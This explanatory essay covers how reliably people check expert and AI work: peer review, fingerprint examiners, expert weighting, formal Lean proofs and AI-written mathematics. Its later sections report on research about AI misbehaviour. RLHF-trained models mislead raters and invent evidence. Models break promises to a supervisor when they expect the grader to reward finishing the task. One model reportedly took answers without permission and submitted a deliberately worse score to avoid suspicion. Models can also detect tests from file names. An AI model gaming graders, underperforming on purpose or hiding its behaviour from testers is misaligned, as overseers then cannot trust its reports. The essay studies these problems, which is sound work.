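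One objection is that a reviewer has no reason to list every error in a hopeless paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, raised this objection in a letter about a similar *BMJ* test with eight planted errors. As one of the reviewers, Greenhalgh had named three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them. The editors never asked, and Greenhalgh suspects that many other reviewers also stopped once they had enough to reject the paper.

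This is a good reason not to read 30% as the share of errors that reviewers can find. But it cannot explain why some reviewers let a paper through. On the first paper, 30% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial, and 42% of those who later dropped out, did not recommend rejection. Schroter and colleagues found that such reviewers detected fewer errors than those who did recommend it. Stopping early would produce the opposite pattern. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed that a paper's randomisation was biased, a basic flaw in a trial, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

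Editors usually ask more than one reviewer. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, three reviewers together would find 1 − 0.71³, or 64%, of the errors. The real figure would be lower because some errors are hard for everyone to find, so a third reviewer is likely to miss what the first two missed. Any audit that compares errors in human and AI work needs human detection rates like these as a baseline.

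### Fingerprints of known origin

Fingerprint examiners did much better than the *BMJ*'s reviewers. An examiner compares a latent print, left on an object by accident, with a known person's print and decides whether the same finger made both. Courts had relied on such decisions for about a century without a large test of their accuracy. After the 2004 Madrid bombings, the FBI matched a print to the wrong man, and a review committee recommended testing examiners.

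*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners on prints that the researchers had collected themselves, so they knew which finger had made each one. They built 744 pairs, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, they searched a database of 58 million people for similar prints. Each examiner judged about 100 pairs and could answer that the prints matched, that they didn't, that the comparison was inconclusive, or that the latent print was too poor to use.

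Examiners declared a false match 6 times in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches, and 85% of them did so at least once. Yet 65% of the participants said they were unaware of having made such a mistake since their training. Kahneman and Klein's second condition would predict this, because examiners seldom find out when they have wrongly excluded a suspect in real casework. Length of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Certified examiners reached a definite conclusion more often than uncertified ones but were about as accurate.

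No two examiners in the test made the same false match, so a second examiner who didn't know the first verdict would probably have caught all six. Examiners repeated each other's false exclusions more often. They wrongly excluded 5.3% of the matching pairs they saw (the total includes pairs they set aside as unusable). If their mistakes were independent, two examiners would both exclude the same true match in 0.053², or about 0.3%, of cases. Ulery and colleagues estimated from the data that the rate was 0.85%, three times as high, because certain distorted prints repeatedly misled examiners. Even so, a second examiner would catch most false exclusions, though many laboratories don't check exclusions.

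The 0.1% figure does not apply to every laboratory or kind of case. Most participants were volunteers, and all of them knew it was a test. In another test, 109 American examiners made false matches at a rate of 3.0%, which fell to zero when a second examiner verified the results. Error rates also depend on how "inconclusive" answers are treated, since an examiner can avoid mistakes by declining to answer. One examiner in Ulery and colleagues' study made no false exclusions but recognised only 5% of the pairs that came from different fingers.

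People still argue about how to count inconclusive answers. In a study of handwriting examiners, 114 false matches made up 3.1% of all decisions on writing by different people. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued for leaving out inconclusive decisions, which raises the figure to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had reported both rates and had not counted inconclusive decisions as correct. The difference between the two rates is small here, but it would grow with the share of inconclusive decisions.

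### Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

Unlike fingerprint examiners, who choose among a few verdicts, many experts have to estimate a number that nobody can measure before it is needed, such as how much radioactive material an accident at a nuclear plant would release. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a way to score such experts and combine their estimates, and set it out in the book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991).

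For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Experts do this for the questions that matter and for a set of seed questions, often about ten, from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, but the experts don't. A seed question for an economist advising on the pension reform might be how much household saving changed after a similar reform abroad.

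The three values divide the scale into four bands. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth should fall into these bands with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let N be the number of seed questions, and let s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) be the shares of them whose true values actually fell into each band. The distance between the two is

I(s,p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the four bands, ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty band adds nothing. I(s,p) is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and grows as they move apart. For a well-calibrated expert answering unrelated questions, 2N·I(s,p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bands because the shares must add up to 1. The calibration score is

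C = P(χ²₃ > 2N·I(s,p))

where χ²₃ is a random variable with that distribution. In words, C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, do worse than this one did.

Suppose that over 10 seed questions the true values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times into the bands below 5%, 5–50%, 50–95% and above 95%. Then s = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), and

I(s,p) = 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) ≈ 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.751

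The statistic 2N·I(s,p) is 20 × 0.751, or about 15, and the score is about 0.002. The expert is overconfident, because six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only one. A colleague whose counts were 1, 4, 4 and 1 would score about 0.83. With so few questions, the chi-squared distribution is only a rough approximation, but it is good enough to tell the two experts apart.

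An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges. Cooke therefore multiplies calibration by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and makes each expert's weight proportional to the product. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. In practice, the weights depend mostly on calibration. The overconfident expert would get only about half a percent of the total weight even with an information score twice the colleague's.

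Researchers disagree about whether this beats giving every expert equal weight. Performance weighting nearly always wins on the seed questions used to set the weights, but that doesn't show how well it would do on new questions. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and tested the result on the missing question. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, and it would win at least that many by chance about one time in five. Cooke replied that this procedure is unfair to performance weighting, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises the expert's weight for that question.

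Abigail Colson and Cooke tried a different division in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). Using 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted estimates scored higher than equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information, and a result that good would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. The weighted estimates were less well calibrated on the new questions, but they scored higher on the combined measure because their ranges were much narrower.

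The evidence favours weighting for someone who needs a precise estimate and can accept some loss of calibration. An engineer setting the height of a flood barrier, who mainly fears a value outside the range, might reasonably prefer equal weights. Both sides had to use seed questions for testing as well as for weighting, because the answers to the questions of interest were unknown. Experts who do well on seed questions may not do well on the questions of interest, and the same uncertainty applies when testers put seed questions to AI systems.

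### What is left to institutions

Checks on human experts have produced strong evidence where somebody could write seed questions that resemble the real work. A court can now learn roughly how often fingerprint examiners declare false matches, which kinds of print mislead them, and how much a second examiner helps. An editor could get similar evidence about mathematical referees by planting gaps in proofs that specialists already understand. Seed questions for the pension forecast would have to come from past reforms or short-term effects, so they would resemble the real question much less. The parties to the dispute over how much weight a government should give to people two centuries from now would not agree on the answers to the seed questions.

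Without such tests, people mostly trust institutions, relying on degrees, licences, journals and professional reputations. This trust may be well placed. Courts trusted fingerprint examiners for a century before researchers tested them and found that false matches were rare. Medical editors had similar reasons to trust their reviewers, who had relevant training and the respect of their colleagues, but in tests those reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors. Before the tests, an outsider could hardly have told from credentials and reputation which profession deserved more trust.

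## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

A referee may spend a few hours judging a paper that took its authors a year. Journals depend on this difference in effort, and so do plans for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, treats it as a general principle that evaluating something is easier than generating it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they could never build. A programmer told which line contains a bug and which input triggers it can confirm the bug much faster than they could have found it.

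### Timetables and programs that halt

Computer science has an exact version of this claim. Suppose a university has to fit 60 exams into five time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 5⁶⁰ possible timetables, or about 10⁴², and no known method stays fast on every large problem of this kind. But a clerk can check a proposed timetable one student at a time, which takes 20,000 comparisons for 2,000 students taking five exams each.

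NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. One such question is whether a clash-free timetable exists, and its certificate is the timetable itself. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer from scratch in polynomial time. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would make checking easier than finding for some problems.

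The definition covers only a "yes" answer that comes with its certificate. If no clash-free timetable exists, there may be no short proof of that.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking an answer is not, in general, easier than finding one. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own text and then does the opposite, running forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if the verdict is "runs forever". The verdict would be wrong either way. So even a beginner can write a program that halts, although no checker can correctly judge every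 program it might be given.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that people who delegate work seldom have to judge arbitrary cases. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches. Deciding whether it passes would take precise instruments and a definition of "tall", so it is simpler to ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if someone asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts only if it finds one, they can reject it and ask for another.

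Another reply is that an author who knows an answer is right can often supply the reason too. A computer can easily multiply two 300-digit primes to make a number with exactly two prime factors. A checker who sees only the product must solve a very hard factoring problem, but one who also gets the primes needs only a multiplication and two quick primality tests. The definition of NP already includes this kind of supporting evidence. In the halting example, the author supplies a program without an argument, and a customer could refuse it.

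A customer who refuses will also turn away correct answers whose reasons are too long or too strange to follow. This does little harm when the question is about piles of sand, but it could do a lot of harm in a pension reform if the best plan rests on reasons that no official can understand.

### One hidden flaw

Wentworth thinks the halting example still matters because it resembles a contest with an adversary. A checker who may receive any program has to be right about all of them, and so does a checker whose opponent is searching for a program that will fool them. Asking for another answer doesn't help if the bad one looks fine. Many websites avoid this problem by not letting users post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to confirm that it is harmless. They accept a simpler format that leaves less room for harm.

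Many of the claims people most want to check cover every case, such as the claim that a program has no security holes or that a proof has no gaps. A single flaw makes such a claim false, so a defender has to look everywhere, while an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw.

Christiano answers by applying the principle again. Finding a security hole may be extremely hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy, because the report can include evidence such as an input that breaks the program. A second AI system could search for the holes. Christiano asked for an example of software with a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would rarely recognise such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare.

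Even if Christiano is right about witnesses, they can only prove that a flaw exists. A search that finds no flaw is good evidence that a program is sound only if the searcher would probably have found one if it were there. So someone has to measure the searcher's detection rate before relying on a clean result.

The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. Christiano thinks checking is usually easier than producing, but accepts that there are many exceptions. Wentworth claims only that one hard-to-check property is enough to prevent safe delegation if safety depends on it, not that most properties are hard to check. One such property may be whether an AI system is strategically deceiving its developers. Leike accepts that there are exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He expects checking to be easier than producing in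 AI alignment research, especially if AI assistants help people find flaws, but is unsure whether anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good.

The dispute is also partly about the difference between "easier" and "easy". Comparing refrigerators is far easier than building a better one, which is a good reason to buy one instead of making it, but a shopper may still be unable to tell whether it will break down in its sixth year. Likewise, refereeing a three-hundred-page proof is easier than discovering it, but this is of little use to a foundation officer who can do neither.

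### What a proof checker establishes

A finite mathematical proof can settle a claim about infinitely many cases. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Nobody could confirm this by trying numbers, but someone who checks every step of a proof can confirm it without searching through cases or trusting the author.

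Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, quotes a definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. Under this definition, a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements. For example, if the list contains "A" and "A implies B", the next line may be "B". Someone who knew no mathematics could check such a list. In practice, mathematicians write for colleagues who can fill in missing steps, and Nesterov knows of nobody who has submitted an article in Hilbert's format.

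Proof assistants make something like Hilbert's format usable. In Lean, the one most popular with mathematicians, people or AI systems write statements and proofs as code, and a program called the kernel checks every inference. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same checks whether or not the author is honest, which largely removes the problem of adversaries if the kernel is sound.

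People can check a proof without fully understanding it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin confirmed the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, though they did not fully understand it.

Formal checking used to take too much work for most research. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems can now turn an ordinary paper into a formal proof. In 2026, Anthropic's system produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean.

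Kernels can have bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed a very short bogus proof that Lean accepted (*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026), and Lean's developers patched the bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the discovery of such bugs that year, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had seen agents try this only when asked to.

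The usual precaution is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, since these are unlikely to share a bug. A public test site now lists 36 checkers. Breitner went further and wrote one that comes with a formal proof of its own soundness. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians checked it with Breitner's program. They could confirm the proof without first having to follow its argument.

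### Does the formal statement mean what people asked?

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement expresses the original question. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three layers that people often run together when they call a proof verified:

- Derivational validity: every step follows from earlier ones. A kernel checks this.
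- Representational fidelity: the formal statement, with all its definitions, means what the original question meant. Someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language has to judge this.
- Epistemic significance: the result is new and matters to the field. Mathematicians work this out over time.

A blog post on Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example of a fidelity failure. Someone writes in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed, but it will never accept a proof of it.

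Mistakes that weaken a statement are more dangerous, since a proof of the weaker statement can succeed. Kallel and El Louadi cite an example from the Kepler conjecture project, which proved that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where the constant c may depend on the packing. The intended statement had one c that works for every packing. The weaker version still bounds the density of each packing as r grows, but it doesn't establish a common rate for all packings. The two statements differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a c".

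Such mistakes also occur when AI does the translation. *Paper2Lean* (2026) reports that four experts compared 494 formal statements from 20 papers with the originals and judged 473 (95.7%) faithful. Lean accepted complete proofs of the other 21.

Kallel and El Louadi adapt a 1988 argument by the philosopher James Fetzer to conclude that no program can close this gap. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would first need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was faithful. The regress ends only when a person decides that a formal text means what people intended.

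This argument shows that mechanical checks can't settle fidelity completely, but they can still provide evidence. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) has one model translate the Lean statement back into plain English without seeing the programmer's comments, and another compare the translation with the original. Other checks test the statement numerically and look for vacuous proofs, such as those that rely on assumptions nothing can satisfy. A successful proof is also some evidence that the definitions are right. The company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, using about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. According to Xena, the fact that Axiom's system could prove the statement is by far the strongest evidence that it is correct. Most wrong definitions would presumably have made the theorem false.

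Kallel and El Louadi measured how much people would need to read to audit ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statements were still hard to audit because they contained 218 definitions written specifically for them. If they had used definitions from mathlib, Lean's shared library, auditors could have relied on the experts who had already checked those. OpenAI's records listed the release as reviewed by AI agents.

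One of the ten results was a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. A critic claimed that the groups in the construction fail a condition that the conjecture requires. People were still arguing four weeks later, and some had asked language models to decide. Kallel and El Louadi take this as evidence that expert readers are scarce. But they also report that the formal statement contains the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean's kernel has already checked that the groups satisfy it, and the critic's objection fails. A specialist who can read Lean would still have to audit the statement's other definitions, one of which may cover a narrower range of cases than usual, but the statement is only 223 lines long.

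### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and that the other two used the same construction. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI said it had formalised 300 main results from the remaining 719 manuscripts, about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026).

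A month later, Xena estimated that about 45% of the papers had at least some Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper.

*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises what a reader should confirm before relying on a formal proof: the statement matches a trusted version, the code compiles without problems, it proves the intended theorem, and an independent kernel accepts the proof. Compiling can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

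Some statements are far easier to audit than others. One of the 722 manuscripts proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses mathlib's definition of the function, and outsiders have rerun the check. A mathematician can therefore audit the statement in minutes and accept the theorem without reading the 199 pages.

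The roughly 400 manuscripts without formal proofs needed human readers. Mathematicians began with the results closest to their own work, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their first impressions within days. Roman Sauer, for example, recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. Such recognition helps a reader judge whether an approach is plausible, but it won't catch a wrong sign. In November a committee of mathematicians introduced MathHelm (2026), a forum for discussing AI-generated papers. Trombetti (2026) had already proposed a similar forum in *ProofForum*, doubting that existing forms of publication could cope with what was coming.

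By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level. The three withdrawals and 14 repairs don't give an error rate, because nobody had read all the manuscripts with equal care. An error in one manuscript can also undermine others that rely on it. A 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relied on two other manuscripts from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

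Human checking can be quick when the right experts want to do it. When OpenAI announced a counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, five mathematicians published, the same day, a shorter version that they had checked. But there were not enough experts to do this for hundreds of results at once. Kallel and El Louadi express the limit as H/a, where H is the expert hours available in a field over some period and a is the hours needed to audit one claim. If 20 specialists can each spare 50 hours a year and an audit takes 25 hours, they can audit 40 claims a year, however many an AI system produces. Kallel and El Louadi expect neither H nor a to improve much in the next few years. They may be too pessimistic about a, since shared definitions and automatic translation back into English should save auditors time.

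### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that theorems become reliable through a social process in which mathematicians read a proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use its result elsewhere. Formal verifications of computer programs are so long and mechanical that nobody reads them, so De Millo and colleagues thought they could never earn the same trust.

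In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a related argument about the 722 manuscripts. He believes results that Lean has checked, but considers this an appeal to authority. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists until the argument compels belief. Friedman sees Lean as a mechanical version of this skeptic, and thinks mathematicians don't really know a result until they have studied the proof and convinced themselves.

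The opposing view is that a correct formal proof establishes a theorem, whether or not anyone has read it. Hales, who values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations and the rules of logic.

Formal checking is better evidence than human review for whether a theorem is true. Human readers miss errors (*BMJ* reviewers missed most of those planted in medical papers), while a proof checker's kernel examines every step. It is reasonable to trust the verdict when several independent checkers agree and people have tried hard to break them. The social process of checking continues, but mathematicians and programmers now scrutinise kernels and shared definitions, which support thousands of proofs at once. This is one reason to take care when adding those definitions to a library. *How to Formalize All of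 Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalise the subject, but warns that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

De Millo and colleagues were right that reading a proof gives people something a certificate can't. Readers learn why a theorem is true and pick up methods they can use on other problems. They also tend to notice if the theorem is misstated, since they have to understand the objects to follow the argument. When a machine checks the steps, someone has to examine the statement separately.

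### What other fields lack

Formal checking works in mathematics because people can agree on an exact statement and a machine can check its proof. Software comes close, because a computer can confirm that a program meets a specification, but someone still has to judge whether the specification captures what users mean by "secure". In medicine, a laboratory can confirm that a patient carries a particular genetic variant, but doctors may still have to decide whether the variant explains the illness.

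Economists could agree on an exact version of the pension forecast, but no machine can check that version today. It would also leave out how the country would have done without the reform.

The disagreement over how much weight to give people two centuries from now is mainly about which premises to accept. Lean could confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of premises, but that would settle little.

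An author in any of these fields can still give reasons along with an answer, as those on Christiano's side of the argument recommend. But a person has to judge the reasons, and may accept a bad one because it is persuasive.

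## Why can a machine's answer be harder to check than a person's?

Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that errors are harder to find in research by AI systems than in research by people. They focus on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One leading plan is for AI agents to do more and more of this research, and eventually to help assess whether the next model is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, and worry instead about honest mistakes that nobody notices.

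Human research contains such mistakes too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. Later research often corrects scientific errors like this one, but a company could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake in its safety assessment. A government that relies on a bad pension forecast has a milder version of this problem.

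Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors may be harder to catch than human ones: AI systems are trained for human approval, their mistakes are unlike human mistakes, their research is correlated, they produce a lot of it, and they can make arguments that people can't follow. Most of these reasons apply well beyond alignment research.

### Redrafting until someone approves

Suppose a model's draft answer to a hard question is correct 5% of the time, and a reviewer passes 90% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones. With one draft per question, the reviewer passes a correct answer on 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of questions and a wrong answer on 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. The other 76.5% of questions get no approved answer.

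Now suppose the model writes a new draft whenever the reviewer rejects one. It needs a little over four drafts on average (1/0.235), and every question ends up with an approved answer. About 81% of those answers (0.19/0.235) are wrong.

An approved answer is as trustworthy with redrafting as without it, since 81% of approved answers were wrong either way. But with single drafts, the reviewer's frequent rejections showed that the questions were too hard for the model. Redrafting hides those rejections from anyone who sees only the final answers, and it raises the number of approved wrong answers per hundred questions from 19 to 81. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe the same limit for models that rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests. If the tests sometimes pass wrong programs, more computing power can't raise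 accuracy above a ceiling, which is 19% in the example above.

Training can make a model's wrong drafts harder to catch. When developers train a model on human feedback, only the errors that raters notice lower the rating, so training tends to remove those errors and leave the others. If training raised the reviewer's pass rate for wrong drafts from 20% to 40% without making more drafts correct, 89% of the approved answers would be wrong, even though the reviewer was as careful as before.

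People also write for approval. An author can send a rejected paper to another journal, and careers depend on pleasing referees. Bowkis and colleagues claim only a difference of degree between people and models, but it could be large, because a paper goes through a few rounds of review while a model in training makes an enormous number of graded attempts.

### Does training really produce convincing errors?

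The best-known experiment used small models that are now long out of date. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge the results, giving readers three minutes for each answer and students with programming experience ten minutes to test each program.

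After Wen and colleagues trained the models, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly any more accurate. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted from the question-answering model rose from 41% to 65% with one training method and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of wrong programs accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

The trained question-answering model invented evidence that readers found convincing. It also argued consistently, whereas before training it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test.

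Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reported serious flaws in the setup. The training code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in roughly 87% of cases. The second model, which supplied the ratings, never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human part of the study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because human raters often can't check long documents either.

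The critique seems right that the experiment shows little about ordinary training, where the grader can usually see the relevant material. But the experiment's flawed setup is quite similar to rating a thirty-year forecast. If neither the model nor the rater can tell which answer is right, training can reward little except persuasiveness.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, the training also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths more common. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the share of accepted AI answers that were wrong, which was 81% in the redrafting example. This share was very high for one kind of explanation that people found persuasive, and lowest when the explanation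 gave points both for and against the answer. Debate between AI systems relies on a similar idea.

A more recent study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), examined what models aim at when they please a grader. High scores don't reveal this, because a model that aims at correct answers and a model that aims at high scores behave identically wherever the grader rewards correct answers. The researchers separated the two aims by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, an automated scoring program, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

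Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a coding task. In the late version, the copy whose grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy whose grader rewarded honesty. In an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

The grader in these results was a scoring program, not a human reviewer, and safety training might have changed the results. Still, the gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, so the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case Anthropic reported with its Claude Mythos model, which got access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

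### Mistakes that reviewers don't look for

Reviewers have limited time, so they focus on the mistakes people usually make. Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which an AI agent tests another model for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file `scheming_test.py`. If the other model can see the file name, it can tell that it is being tested, and its good behaviour proves very little. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so wording that no reviewer would suspect could reveal a test in the same way.

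*IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level mathematics problems, provides some evidence that models make unusual mistakes. Human graders found fundamental misunderstandings in 10% of the models' solutions, including some that a professional in the area would be unlikely to have. The models almost never admitted that they were stuck. Models have since improved so much at mathematics that the 10% figure is out of date.

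The graders did notice these misunderstandings, and a mistake may be easier to spot when no mathematician would make it. The file name is more worrying because it looks ordinary. Once someone has reported a leak of this kind, reviewers can easily check for another, but a new model may make new mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong answers pass a fixed set of checks more often, and recommends remeasuring a checker's error rate whenever the model changes.

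A checker can also reject correct work because it is unfamiliar. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 AI proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong. They confirmed errors in 26, all of which the AI later repaired. The other three were correct, but the judge had compared them with a longer human proof and marked them down for omitting a case that the statement did not require. A human reviewer who expects a proof to take the usual route could make the same mistake.

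### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if every piece of research is sound on its own terms, people can combine the pieces badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. A reader who treats them as independent will feel quite safe, but all ten may assume the same wrong theory of how models come to behave as they do.

The effect can be large. Suppose the reader starts at even odds that the model is safe, and each paper doubles those odds. Ten independent papers would bring the odds to 1,024 to 1, leaving a risk of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, which would make them worthless and leave the odds even. The risk is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, fifty times higher. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of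 them.

Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal the problem either. If someone tosses two coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but all three together are not, because any two determine the third. Papers within a group can depend on one another in a similar way.

AI systems add to the problem because many agents may be copies of one model, and even different models may share training data or learn from the same flawed ratings. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that if AI judges share blind spots, adding more of them can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. For example, if each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine will accept it about 73% of the time, even if their votes are otherwise independent.

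Human researchers also share teachers, methods and fashions, and belief in the aether was a mistake shared by a whole profession. How much worse AI systems are depends on how often their mistakes coincide, which researchers can measure on questions with known answers. Basing a decision on a few key papers would simplify the problem, but if an AI agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

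### More than anyone can read

AI agents can produce research much faster than people, so there will be more errors in total, and reviewers will be under pressure to hurry. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, received 284,486 submissions in 2025, 53% more than in 2022. Submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were 30% higher than in the same months of 2025. Not all of this growth is due to AI.

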